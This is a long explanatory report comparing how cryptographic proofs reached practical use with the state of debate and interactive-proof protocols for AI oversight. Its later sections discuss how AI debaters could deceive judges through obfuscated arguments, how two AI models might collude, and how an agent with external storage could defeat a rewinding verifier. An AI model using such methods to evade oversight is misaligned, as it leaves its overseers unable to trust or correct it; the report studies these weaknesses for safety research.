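An AI company that used a proved alignment scheme to train a model would probably change the scheme in similar ways. Someone would then have to work out what the altered scheme still guarantees.

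In multi-party computation, such a change can let a wrong result go unnoticed. When three servers multiplied Ann's 6 by Ben's 7, they combined the shares 68, 74 and 60 to get 42. If the third server had sent 61, the result would have been 43, and nobody would have noticed, because any three points fit some parabola. The Danish sugar-beet auction accepted this risk and assumed that all three servers would follow the rules. The 1988 theorems also cover cheating, but only if fewer than a third of the servers cheat, so a group of three can't tolerate even one cheater.

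Toshinori Araki's fast AES computation of 2016 also assumed that the servers would follow the protocol. A year later he and others published a version that catches cheating, in which each server sends seven bits per "and" gate instead of one. By 2019 other cryptographers had cut this to about one bit for large computations. Researchers gave up a guarantee to gain speed and later recovered it with little extra communication.

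They have no such remedy for collusion between two servers, so the farmers had to rely on Danisco and the growers' association having opposite interests. Debate between AI systems also depends on how the parties behave. Guan and colleagues point out that it assumes one of the two debaters is truthful.

### When a hash function asks the questions

Most proof systems now in use rely on Fiat and Shamir's method, which removes the conversation between prover and verifier by replacing the verifier's random challenges with the outputs of a hash function. The security proofs usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, whose outputs are truly random, but a real hash function is a short public program. In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Practitioners weren't very worried, because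 nobody would have built those schemes except to show that this could happen.

In January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found the same kind of failure in a realistic proof system based on the GKR protocol. In the interactive version, which is still sound, a dishonest prover can't know the verifier's questions in advance. When a hash function supplies the questions instead, they come from a known calculation, and the program whose result she wants to prove can include that calculation. The researchers showed that, whichever hash function the designers choose, someone can write a program for which the system accepts a proof of a false result.

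The attacker has to choose the program, so this doesn't directly threaten an age check whose program Google has already chosen. Systems that accept programs from strangers are more exposed. A developer would also be more exposed if they let an untrusted AI model write a program and then prove the program's output.

Rothblum is also one of the designers of the rewinding protocol for checking AI models, which uses no hash function. Because the verifier resets the model after each question, the model can't base its answers on earlier questions. Guan and colleagues also applied this idea to Flock, an existing proof system, and the prover ran about twice as fast.

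Part of that gain came from a lower security target. A prover who works alone with a hash function can keep trying until it produces convenient questions, so Flock's designers want cheating to take about 2¹²⁸ steps. A prover who faces a live verifier gets one attempt, so a one-in-2⁴⁰ chance of success is low enough. (Someone who could make a billion attempts a second in private would need only about 18 minutes to make 2⁴⁰ of them.)

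In return, this approach must assume that restoring the model erases everything it learned in the meantime, which other proof systems don't need to assume. Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if the prover has external storage that the verifier doesn't reset. An AI agent that can save files or send messages might well have such storage.

### The attack on HAWK

A guarantee can also fail because its underlying assumption is false. For many public-key schemes, cryptographers have proved that an efficient attack would yield an efficient solution to a particular mathematical problem. But *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) notes that the difficulty of these problems is still an open question.

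HAWK was a signature scheme in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, to find signatures that can withstand quantum computers. In a tiny version of it, the secret key is two arrows, one to the point (2, 1) and one to (3, 2). The public key gives their squared lengths, 5 and 13, and the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. To forge signatures, an attacker needs any pair of whole-number arrows that gives the same three numbers, such as (1, 2) and (2, 3). Finding such a pair is easy in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, uses 1,024.

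In May 2026 NIST advanced HAWK to the third round and encouraged further analysis of its main assumption. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already proved in their paper *HAWK* that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice would halve the number of security bits, but nobody knew of such a symmetry.

Two Anthropic researchers, Straznickas and Weis, published an attack on HAWK on 28 July. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* uses a symmetry of HAWK's number system that earlier attacks had ignored. With only the public key, an attacker can calculate a lattice with half as many dimensions, in which one of the shortest vectors leads to the secret key. For HAWK-512, the hardest step now involves 257 dimensions instead of 452, and the work grows exponentially with the dimension.

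| Version | Designers' estimate of the attack | Proved upper bound | Estimate by the designers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ operations | 2¹⁰⁸ | About 2⁸¹ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ operations | 2¹⁸² | About 2¹⁴⁷ |

Ignoring the time it takes to access memory, a machine that did 10¹⁸ operations a second would need ten million years for 2¹⁰⁸ operations, but only four weeks for 2⁸¹. Nobody has recovered a HAWK-512 key, but Straznickas and Weis recovered two keys for HAWK-256, a smaller version intended as a challenge, each within a few hours on one server. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition the next day.

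AI did most of the mathematics, and Straznickas and Weis describe their own part as mainly directing, organising and verifying its work. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that one AI agent rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before a second agent made it work, and that such a result takes about $100,000 and a week of the model's time.

AI also helped defend HAWK. In June, four researchers had proposed a much faster attack that depended on four unproved assumptions. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes testing the attack over two days with the help of AI models. One step worked in 17 of 2,467 trials at a very small size and in none of 51 trials at twice that size. He traced the problem to one of the assumptions. Both episodes took place within about five weeks.

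The older AES cipher resisted attack better. Anthropic's model improved on the best known attack, which dated from 2013, against a version with seven of the usual ten rounds, but the full cipher remains safe. In related tests, another model found a mistake in the published security proof of KINDI, an encryption scheme, and turned it into a working attack. So a published theorem may be false even if its assumptions hold.

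### Exponential time and elliptic curves

Some of the assumptions that fell in 2026 were much more general. Suppose you have to set n switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches, such as "x is on, or y is off, or z is on". Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that such problems take exponential time in the worst case. The hypothesis would rule out, for example, a method that takes 2 to the power √n steps. For 10,000 switches, that method would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

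For about 25 years, theorists had relied on the exponential time hypothesis to show that many algorithms were close to the best possible. In October 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI independently refuted it. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. Anthropic's proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

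The refutation removes the support for many theorems, but it has not made any program faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's best version of the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store a problem that large.

Cryptographers quickly looked for consequences. On an elliptic curve, it is easy to add a point to itself k times but hard to work out k from the result. For the curves that protect much of the web, the best general method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. On 28 October Akshima, Eike Kiltz and six colleagues published *A Subexponential Time Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithm*. Guan and colleagues explain that it builds on the refutations. Running OpenAI's algorithm gives an attack no advantage at any key size that a computer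 could store.

A more practical attack may also exist. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The agency mentioned recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst was less sure, because the algorithms the agency still allows also appear in its earlier guidance. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat.

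As int08h points out in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), nobody has published an attack on P-256, the curve at the centre of the rumours. Cryptographers also call a scheme broken when an attack beats its claimed security, even if the attack would take far too long to run. Google nevertheless plans to have Chrome stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys in March 2027.

If someone learned to forge P-256 signatures, Google's age checks could fail even though their proof system is sound. Governments commonly use P-256 to sign digital identity cards, so a phone could then correctly prove that a fake card had a valid signature, and a 12-year-old could pass as an adult.

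*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that organisations should judge their readiness by how easily they can change algorithms, instead of trusting any one of them. Changing methods is harder for AI developers. If they learned that an assumption behind an alignment scheme was false, they would have to retrain the model, which might already be doing important work. They might also not find out in time. Straznickas and Weis could show that they had recovered a key by signing a message with it, but there is no equally simple way to show that a model's good behaviour won't last.

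## How long it took and what drove the change

Ten well-known cryptographic results took a median of 17 years to get from a feasibility proof to production use, with a range of two to 35 years. Two others have not reached it yet. Methods that needed little computation from the start reached production soonest. Most of the rest first needed better algorithms, and then someone with a reason to use them.

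### Twelve results and their dates

| Result | Idea | Feasibility proof | First implementation | First production use | Wide use | Delay from proof to production (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | 1976 | 1977 | 1977 | 1987 | 1990s | 10 |
| Blind signatures (digital cash) | 1982 | 1982 | By 1994 | 1995 | 2022 | 13 |
| Zero-knowledge identification | 1985 | 1985 | 1988 | 1990 | 2010s | 5 |
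| Secure multi-party computation (MPC) | 1982 | 1987 | 2004 | 2008 | Not yet | 21 |
| Oblivious RAM | 1987 | 1987 | 2008 | 2022 | Not yet | 35 |
| Short proofs for general programs (SNARKs) | 1991 | 1992 | 2012 | 2016 | 2020s | 24 |
| Private information retrieval (PIR), one server | 1995 | 1997 | 2005 | 2024 | Not yet | 27 |
| Lattice-based encryption | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 2022 | 2024 | 25 |
| Identity-based encryption | 1984 | 2001 | 2001 | 2003 | Not yet | 2 |
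| Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) | 1978 | 2009 | 2010 | 2021 | Not yet | 12 |
| Checking a quantum computer with an ordinary one | 2004 | 2018 | None | None | None | 8 so far |
| Program obfuscation | 2001 | 2020 | 2014 | None | None | 6 so far |

Oblivious RAM hides which records a program reads, even from whoever stores them. The simplest method is to read every record every time. Evans (2017), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, traces a more efficient method to a 1987 paper by Oded Goldreich. In 2022 the messaging service Signal described using oblivious RAM to find out which of a user's contacts have accounts.

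Identity-based encryption lets you encrypt a message with just the recipient's email address, even if the recipient doesn't have a key yet. Adi Shamir asked for such a scheme in 1984. Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin found a practical one in 2001, and a company that Boneh co-founded was selling it two years later.

Lattice-based encryption relies on problems about grids of points that even quantum computers seem unable to solve quickly. OpenSSH, the standard software for remote logins, has used it by default since 2022. Urmila Mahadev proved in 2018 that an ordinary computer can check a quantum computer's results, but nobody has built a quantum computer that could run her protocol on a useful problem.

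Production dates are less certain than publication dates. The delay for lattice-based encryption would fall from 25 years to 19 if Google's 2016 trial in Chrome were counted, and the overall median would fall from 17 to 16. The 1987 date for public-key encryption is when the US government introduced secure telephones that relied on it, though smaller products may have come earlier.

"Wide use" means that many organisations rely on a method, so use by Apple alone isn't enough, even on a billion devices. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) still describe MPC adoption as limited, because it requires too many resources and developers get little guidance on which protocol to choose.

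### Calculating the median

The ten completed delays, in order, are 2, 5, 10, 12, 13, 21, 24, 25, 27 and 35 years. The median is 17 years, halfway between 13 and 21.

If we count from when the idea was first proposed, the median rises to 25.5 years and the range becomes 5 to 43. FHE changes most, from 12 years to 43, because cryptographers took 31 years to find a method. Identity-based encryption goes from 2 years to 19 for the same reason.

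The delays are shorter when measured from the method that people ended up using. They are about four years for Zcash's proofs, nine for the encryption in Microsoft's password check and ten for Signal's oblivious RAM. For these results, much of the longer delay was spent finding better theorems.

The two unfinished results also contain some information. We don't know their delays, but we know that one is longer than six years and the other longer than eight. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and their usual solution works here too:

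1. Start with all 12 results. Two reached production within five years, so 10 of the 12, or 83%, were still waiting.
2. The unfinished results drop out at six and eight years, because nobody can observe them any longer than that. The other eight now stand in for the whole 83%, so each represents 10.4 percentage points.
3. The results that took 10, 12 and 13 years bring the share still waiting down to 52%. The next one, at 21 years, brings it down to 42%.

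The share falls below half at 21 years, which is the new median. If we instead assume neither unfinished result will ever reach production, the median is 22.5 years.

None of these figures is precise. Even if the ten completed results were a random sample, the true median delay could plausibly be almost anywhere from 5 to 27 years. For it to lie outside that range, at least nine of the ten delays would have to fall on the same side of the median. The chance of that is about 2%, the same as getting at least nine heads or at least nine tails in ten coin tosses.

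These results are a biased sample because they are famous. If the list also included ten forgotten theorems from the 1990s, only 10 of the 22 results would have reached production, and the typical result would be unused. The cases also overlap. Apple's private lookups and Microsoft's password check use closely related lattice encryption, so one advance helped several of the cases in the table.

MPC took 17 years to get its first notable implementation and SNARKs took 20, but each reached production four years later. Five of the ten results were in production within five years of their first implementation, and the other five took between 10 and 24 years.

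### Better methods or faster machines

Public-key encryption benefited most from faster hardware. Web browsers in 1995 used basically the same RSA calculation that was published in the 1970s, although a shortcut had made decryption about four times faster. If processors doubled in speed every two years, they became roughly 500 times faster over the same period.

Almost all of the progress in short proofs came from better methods. Setty and colleagues assumed the same 2.4 GHz processor when they compared the original design with their own, so faster hardware does not explain the difference.

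FHE is a mixture of the two, and the published timings let us roughly separate them. Bootstrapping, the step that removes noise from encrypted data, took Gentry and Halevi up to 30 minutes on one processor in 2010. Zama reports 53 milliseconds on a processor in 2021, two milliseconds on a graphics card in 2024, and 0.945 milliseconds more recently, which is about 1.9 million times faster than in 2010.

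The improvement up to 2021 was about 34,000-fold. Even if processors had become ten times faster by then, better methods and code would account for a factor of 3,400. Moving to graphics cards brought another factor of 56, partly through a new algorithm that can do more steps at once. If we credit all of that gain to hardware, hardware explains a factor of at most 560 overall, and better methods and code explain at least 3,400.

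This comparison is rough because the recent version handles four bits at a time and the two schemes have different security levels. Zama also had to adopt more demanding settings after researchers found a new attack, so the methods improved more than the timings suggest.

Cryptographers sometimes quote much faster progress. *A Decade (or So) of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Gentry, 2021) includes a slide in which Jung Hee Cheon says that homomorphic encryption gets eight times faster every year. The figures for processors up to 2021 imply about 2.6 times a year. Cheon's chart measures time per bit, so packing more data into each operation counts as an improvement even if nobody gets a result sooner.

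*Homomorphic AES Evaluation using NTRU* (Doroz, Hu and Sunar, 2014) cut the time per block for encrypted AES about 44-fold compared with 2012, but mostly by processing more blocks at once. The whole run was only five hours shorter, which barely helps someone who needs one block.

Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek report in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2018) that MPC became more than 100,000 times faster after the Fairplay system of 2004, thanks to better cryptography, protocols, networks and hardware. They don't say how much each contributed. If computers doubled in speed every two years, hardware would explain a factor of 128 over those 14 years and leave a factor of about 800 for everything else.

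Some of these improvements can't continue indefinitely. Kumar notes that certain MPC protocols already send as little data as theorists have proved possible. Faster computers don't do much to reduce the cost of sending data. Evans estimated that creating one digital signature with a general-purpose protocol cost $0.33 if both machines were in the same Amazon region, but about $37 if one was at Amazon and the other at Microsoft, because of the charge for moving data.

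### Using the expensive part less

Developers can also make a slow method practical by using it less often. Kumar helped design JEDI, which encrypts readings from small battery-powered sensors. It lets a building's owner give someone access to certain sensors for a limited time, but the encryption this requires would quickly drain the batteries if it ran for every reading. JEDI therefore runs the slow step only when the hour changes and uses ordinary encryption in between. A sensor that sends a reading every 30 seconds runs the slow step once for every 120 readings, and its battery lasts several years. The drawback is that owners can set access times only to the nearest hour.

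Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. In Yao's method for two-party computation, Alice could cheat by sending Bob a circuit that computes the wrong thing. In the standard defence, she prepares many versions of the circuit, more than 100 for reasonable security in Evans's account, and Bob inspects a random selection. Alice and Bob can instead run the computation twice, swapping roles, and securely compare the results. This only doubles the work and still guarantees a correct answer, but a cheater can learn one extra bit about the other person's data.

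Leaking one bit may not matter much in a statistical study with thousands of inputs, but if the secret is whether someone has a particular disease, one bit could reveal it. Cryptographers can't decide in advance whether a weaker guarantee is good enough, because that depends on the task.

### Who needed it

| Result | What made it affordable | First users |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | Mainly faster processors | US government |
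| Blind signatures | Affordable from the start | A few thousand bank customers |
| Zero-knowledge identification | Affordable from the start | Satellite broadcasters |
| MPC | Better methods and a simple task | Sugar-beet farmers |
| Oblivious RAM | Better methods and protected areas inside processors | Signal |
| SNARKs | Better methods | Buyers of a private cryptocurrency |
| PIR | Better methods | Apple |
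| Lattice-based encryption | Better methods | People worried about future quantum computers |
| Identity-based encryption | Affordable from the start | Companies that send confidential email |
| FHE | Better methods and a narrower task | Microsoft |

The three results that were efficient enough to use from the start took 2, 5 and 13 years to reach production. The median for the other seven was 24 years. This fits the idea that initial efficiency largely determines the delay, but lattice-based encryption is an exception. One version, NTRU, was already fast in the 1990s. Most people had no reason to switch until quantum computers began to look like a serious threat, and NIST started a competition for replacements in 2016.

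Public money paid for much of the early engineering. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding work on encrypted computation around 2011, with a reported budget of about $20 million. It also helped fund the academic research behind Zcash, and Intel developed its Heracles chip under a later DARPA programme. The US National Science Foundation funded research on checking computations when the systems were, according to the grant summary on Grantome, "still not practical in the normal sense".

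Blockchain investors arrived later and spent much more. In 2015 Walfish and Blumberg wrote that no proof system was practical enough for its inventors to raise venture capital. Seven years later StarkWare, which academics helped found to sell such proofs to blockchain users, raised $100 million at a valuation of $8 billion. Zama raised $73 million in 2024, more than three times the reported budget of DARPA's first programme.

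This order of events suggests that public funding and university research made the proofs nearly practical, and that money from cryptocurrency then paid for turning them into products. We can't tell from it how long the second step would have taken without cryptocurrency. Money also doesn't guarantee success. DARPA started a research effort on program obfuscation around 2015, but obfuscation is still impractical.

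### Software, standards and 21 experts

By the late 2010s, computing time was often a small part of the cost. Evans describes using MPC to match 35,000 medical graduates with hospital places. The run took 17 hours and cost about $15 in computing. He estimates that paying the programmers market wages would have cost about $1 million. Software libraries spread the cost of programming over many users, and Gentry's 2021 talk lists over a dozen libraries and toolkits for homomorphic encryption.

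Standards also help a method spread, but people may then use it in ways that its proof doesn't cover. Backendal and Haller (2024), in *Thriving in Between Theory and Practice*, give the example of HMAC, a standard way of combining a secret key with a message. The original proof covered keys of one fixed length. Designers of later protocols, including the one that secures web connections, used keys of other lengths and sometimes put the secret where the message should go. In analyses of at least five protocols, researchers assumed that this was safe. Nobody proved it for the ways people actually use HMAC until 2023.

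For *The Challenges of Bringing Cryptography from Research Papers to Products*, Fischer, Trummová and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts, each with at least ten years' experience, why so many results never become products. The team began with three researchers whose protocols or applications are widely used, then invited people whom the interviewees recommended. The median interview lasted 84 minutes. The team also showed later interviewees provocative quotations from earlier ones and asked whether they agreed.

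Many blamed academic incentives. Universities and funders reward papers, and as one expert put it, "practical impact does not get you papers at CRYPTO", a leading conference. Another complained that academics remove safety checks from their code to make it look faster. Some companies copy this code straight into their products, and their engineers lack the skills to check it. Few people understand both the mathematics and the engineering well enough to translate between academics and engineers, and those who do can earn more at large technology companies.

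Standards meetings bring in people with goals other than security. Late in the design of the current protocol for secure web connections, a group representing large American financial firms tried to bring back an older way of exchanging keys. Security experts had removed it because it let anyone who later stole a server's key read past messages. The firms wanted to keep monitoring their own traffic cheaply.

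Even good, efficient cryptography can fail because people don't like using it. Software for encrypting email has existed since the 1990s and runs easily on any computer. Fischer and colleagues cite a study of 27 years of email at a large university, in which only about 5% of users had ever encrypted or signed a message and 0.06% of emails were encrypted. One expert explained that people would rather be able to search and easily recover their old messages than encrypt them.

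De Viti and colleagues treat heavy computation as a central obstacle, but it isn't among the five main obstacles that Fischer and colleagues identify. This is probably because the experts Fischer and colleagues interviewed talked mostly about methods that are already fast, such as encryption for email and the web. The interviews are therefore better evidence about the last stages of adoption than about the decades before a method becomes fast enough to use. Fischer and colleagues also looked for people with successful projects and chose not to count how many held each view, so their study can't show which obstacles matter most.

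They recommend that researchers who want people to use their work look for improvements that also benefit service providers. When WhatsApp introduced end-to-end encryption, its users didn't have to choose between a secure app and a convenient one.

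## How far debate and interactive proofs for AI oversight have come

Debate and related protocols are the most developed part of alignment theory. The first theorem, from 2018, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Theorists have since removed that assumption and several others, usually by narrowing the range of questions a protocol can handle. In October 2026 one group ran such a protocol on a toy problem.

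### Debaters with unlimited computing power

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. They answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which said the most true and useful things. If the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the price of flights. But if both debaters play as well as possible, this one line of argument is evidence about all the others, because a debater with a better objection would have used it.

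The game can be short even when the question is enormous. Suppose Alice says there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says 15 for 1 to 50 and 11 for 51 to 100. The second figure should be 10, so Bob picks that half and Alice has to split it again. After at most seven halvings, she is making a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime, and the judge can check that 91 = 7 × 13. For primes up to 2⁴⁰⁰, the game takes 400 halvings.

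Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The judge needs only polynomial time, but both debaters have to play perfectly. In a debate over the number of primes up to 2⁴⁰⁰, one debater must know which half of the range the other has miscounted, and the best counting method the paper cites takes about 2²⁰⁰ steps. Since the theorem puts no limit on the debaters' work, it doesn't show that debate is feasible. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy. They expect debate to work with people only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they regard as a question for experiments.

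"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was a small program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. With six random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, it was right 88.9% of the time.

### Why the proofs have to relativize

An older theorem, IP = PSPACE, covers the same problems as debate using a single prover, who may lie freely. It doesn't need the honest opponent that debate requires, but it no longer holds when part of the computation is a person's judgment.

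Its proof turns logic into arithmetic by replacing "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the right answers when x and y are 0 or 1. Anyone can also calculate them for other numbers, though the results have no logical meaning. For x = 5 and y = 3, "x and y" comes to 15 and "x or y" comes to −7. The verifier tries such numbers at random, because a false claim about a polynomial is wrong at almost every point.

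Suppose the computation includes a lawyer's verdict on a contract. Let x be 1 if the contract caps damages and y be 1 if it requires arbitration, and let each be 0 otherwise. The lawyer can judge all four kinds of contract, but she can't say how good a contract is when x = 5 and y = 3. The verifier could collect her four verdicts, find a formula that fits them and evaluate it at that point. With 100 yes-or-no features, however, this would take 2¹⁰⁰ verdicts.

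Debate avoids the problem because the last question is always one the judge can understand, about an actual clause or number. Its theorem therefore relativizes, meaning that it stays true whatever oracle the parties consult. Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks an interactive proof has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Ordinary SNARKs don't meet this standard.

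### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate in 2020 with people as both debaters and judges. *Debate update* describes their debates on physics questions, such as ones about icebergs or a ball on a string. Dishonest debaters could dodge questions or change what their words meant halfway through. Barnes and Christiano designed stricter rules against this, including one that works only for AI debaters. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt its answers.

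They found no rule that would stop what they called *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits, has smaller prime factors. A standard test proves that it does, though nobody has found them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she can't say which without locating a factor. If she guesses, her opponent splits the range again, and the debate almost always ends on a true statement.

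Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this trick. They were more worried about the physics debates, because honest arguments looked much the same as dishonest ones. They partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded. The largest disagreement over any final step was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step.

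They concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small or robust enough for a random search to find a flaw. They also believed that many important decisions have no such argument supporting them. Since then, theorists have mostly been working out which arguments qualify.

### Arguments the debaters can write out in full

One solution is to accept only arguments short enough for the debaters to work through completely. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that the honest debater can then win with a polynomial amount of work, while the judge examines only one disputed step. They used the proof language Lean to check their main theorem about uncertain human judgments by computer.

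People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the protocol treats each human judgment as a probability. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates its rules with explicit constants. Suppose one debater, Alice, says that 70% of lawyers would approve a certain clause. To settle on a single answer, each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and they keep the fractional part of the sum. From 0.62 and 0.85 they get 0.47, which is below 0.70, so the clause counts as approved. Neither debater can steer the result, because neither sees the other's number before choosing. If the other debater, Bob, thinks the 70% is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge collects opinions on that clause alone.

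The number of opinions the judge needs depends on how stable the argument is, not on how long it is. In a very stable argument, moving every probability by one percentage point moves the final probability by at most one point. The judge then rules against Alice if her figure differs from his measurement by a sixth of a percentage point, and he collects at least 20 million opinions to make that measurement. At a minute each, 20 million opinions would take 38 years without a break.

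Theorists usually choose such constants to keep a proof simple, so an engineer could probably reduce them a lot. But when opinion is evenly divided, measuring it to within a sixth of a percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 350,000 answers. Alice would also have to predict people's answers that accurately.

The amount of work the debaters must do also limits the protocol. If each claim rests on 99 sub-claims, an argument three levels deep has 970,299 sub-claims at the bottom, which an AI system could work through. An argument ten levels deep has about 9 × 10¹⁹, which is far too many.

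### Letting Bob be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, proposes a protocol for arguments too large to write out. Alice still splits her claim into sub-claims, but Bob no longer has to find the false one. Instead, he gives each sub-claim a probability, and Alice must choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low.

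Suppose Alice divides the search for the smallest factor of RSA-2048 into 100 ranges and claims that every range is empty. Bob gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't identify which of Bob's estimates is badly wrong, and she gains almost nothing by dividing up the false claim this way.

But an honest argument with the same structure wouldn't succeed either. If the number were prime, every figure should be 100%, so the answer depends on a difference of one percentage point per sub-claim. The theorem therefore covers only stable arguments, in which errors as small as Bob's don't change the conclusion. Several independent pieces of evidence for the same claim can make an argument stable.

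The guarantee is weaker than the earlier ones. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that it holds on average over many questions, so it can fail on a particular one. For every dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has a winning reply, but that reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways.

The protocol also requires a lot of computation. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists several open research problems about this. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the proof that he has a good strategy uses an exponential-time algorithm. Alice's work includes a factor of 2^q, where q is the number of sub-claims in each claim. This factor is about a thousand with ten sub-claims and 6 × 10²⁹ with 99.

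### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in October 2026 for the same class of arguments. In their example, Alice defends a modelling assumption in a piece of social science. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice claims that 66 of them qualify.

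If the assumption is unsupported, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 sub-claims must be false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and, without needing to know which are false, has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one.

The debate then moves to the paper he picked. Suppose Alice's case for that paper also rests on 99 sub-claims, of which she says two-thirds hold, and this repeats once more. After three levels, a person judges a single sub-claim. If Alice's original claim was false, that sub-claim is false with probability at least (1/4)³, or one in 64. About 190 runs, with one human judgment each, are therefore enough to catch her 95% of the time. Checking every third-level sub-claim would take 99³ = 970,299 judgments.

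The 4 is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, rounded. To calculate it, you give each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors that would flip the verdict has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. In the example, each of the 66 sub-claims gets a weight of 1/17, so the sum is about 3.9. Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, so the method also works when some pieces of evidence matter more than others.

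If Alice claims that only 50 of the 99 papers qualify, a single error could flip the majority. The sensitivity is then 50, and three such levels would take on the order of 125,000 runs. The protocol limits sensitivity, and Alice loses immediately if Bob shows that she has exceeded the limit. She loses even if exactly 50 papers do qualify, so a defeat doesn't prove that her claim was false. A contract that any one bad clause would ruin is even more fragile, because its sensitivity equals the number of clauses.

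Within these limits, the guarantee is much stronger than in the 2025 protocol. It holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Alice must still be able to answer every sub-claim she proposes. Deep debates also still require many runs, about a million for ten levels with a sensitivity of 4.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. In the three-level example, any such method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 50 judgments. Better mathematics and programming made general proof systems vastly more efficient, but they can't greatly reduce the number of human judgments needed here unless someone finds a way to exploit more structure in how people judge.

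### Doing without the second debater

In the example of the 99 papers, a short program could do Bob's job, because he only has to count the sub-claims and pick one at random. Chen and colleagues had already shown in July 2026 that robust computations don't need a second AI model. Removing the second model matters because the two might collude, or one might argue much better than the other.

Sampling a few answers and checking them with the lawyer isn't enough by itself, because later questions can depend on earlier answers. For example, the computation might ask about clause 12 only if the lawyer objected to clause 3. If the verifier asks for question 500 and its answer, the prover could send a question that the computation would never have asked, along with the answer the lawyer really would give to it.

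Chen and colleagues therefore make the prover commit to the whole list of questions and answers at the start. Once the list is fixed, the lawyer's answers are ordinary data, so the verifier can use classical proof methods to check that the computation leads from them to the claimed result. The verifier then asks the lawyer about a few random entries. If the result is false, robustness ensures that many entries are wrong.

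The protocol has several versions. The one that requires the least work from the verifier uses a hash function for the commitment, as Joe Kilian did in 1992, so it is sound only against provers who can't break the hash. The versions without cryptography are sound against any prover, but the verifier's work still grows with the size of the computation. Another version needs only one query to the oracle, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. You can convert a database into such a polynomial, but you can't convert the judgment of a human expert, such as a lawyer.

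All of these protocols require a full description of the computation in advance, including every question a person might have to answer. Li and colleagues let Alice invent her sub-claims as she goes, which suits open-ended research better. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how to check a task that the developer can't describe.

### Rewinding the model

The rewinding protocol of Guan and colleagues needs no commitment, because the developer can restore the model to an earlier state. The prover computes a long, encoded record of the computation but doesn't send it. The verifier then saves the prover's state, asks for one symbol of the record, restores the saved state and asks for another. Since the prover can't adapt each answer to the other questions, the record is in effect fixed in advance. The saved copies in Barnes and Christiano's rule served much the same purpose.

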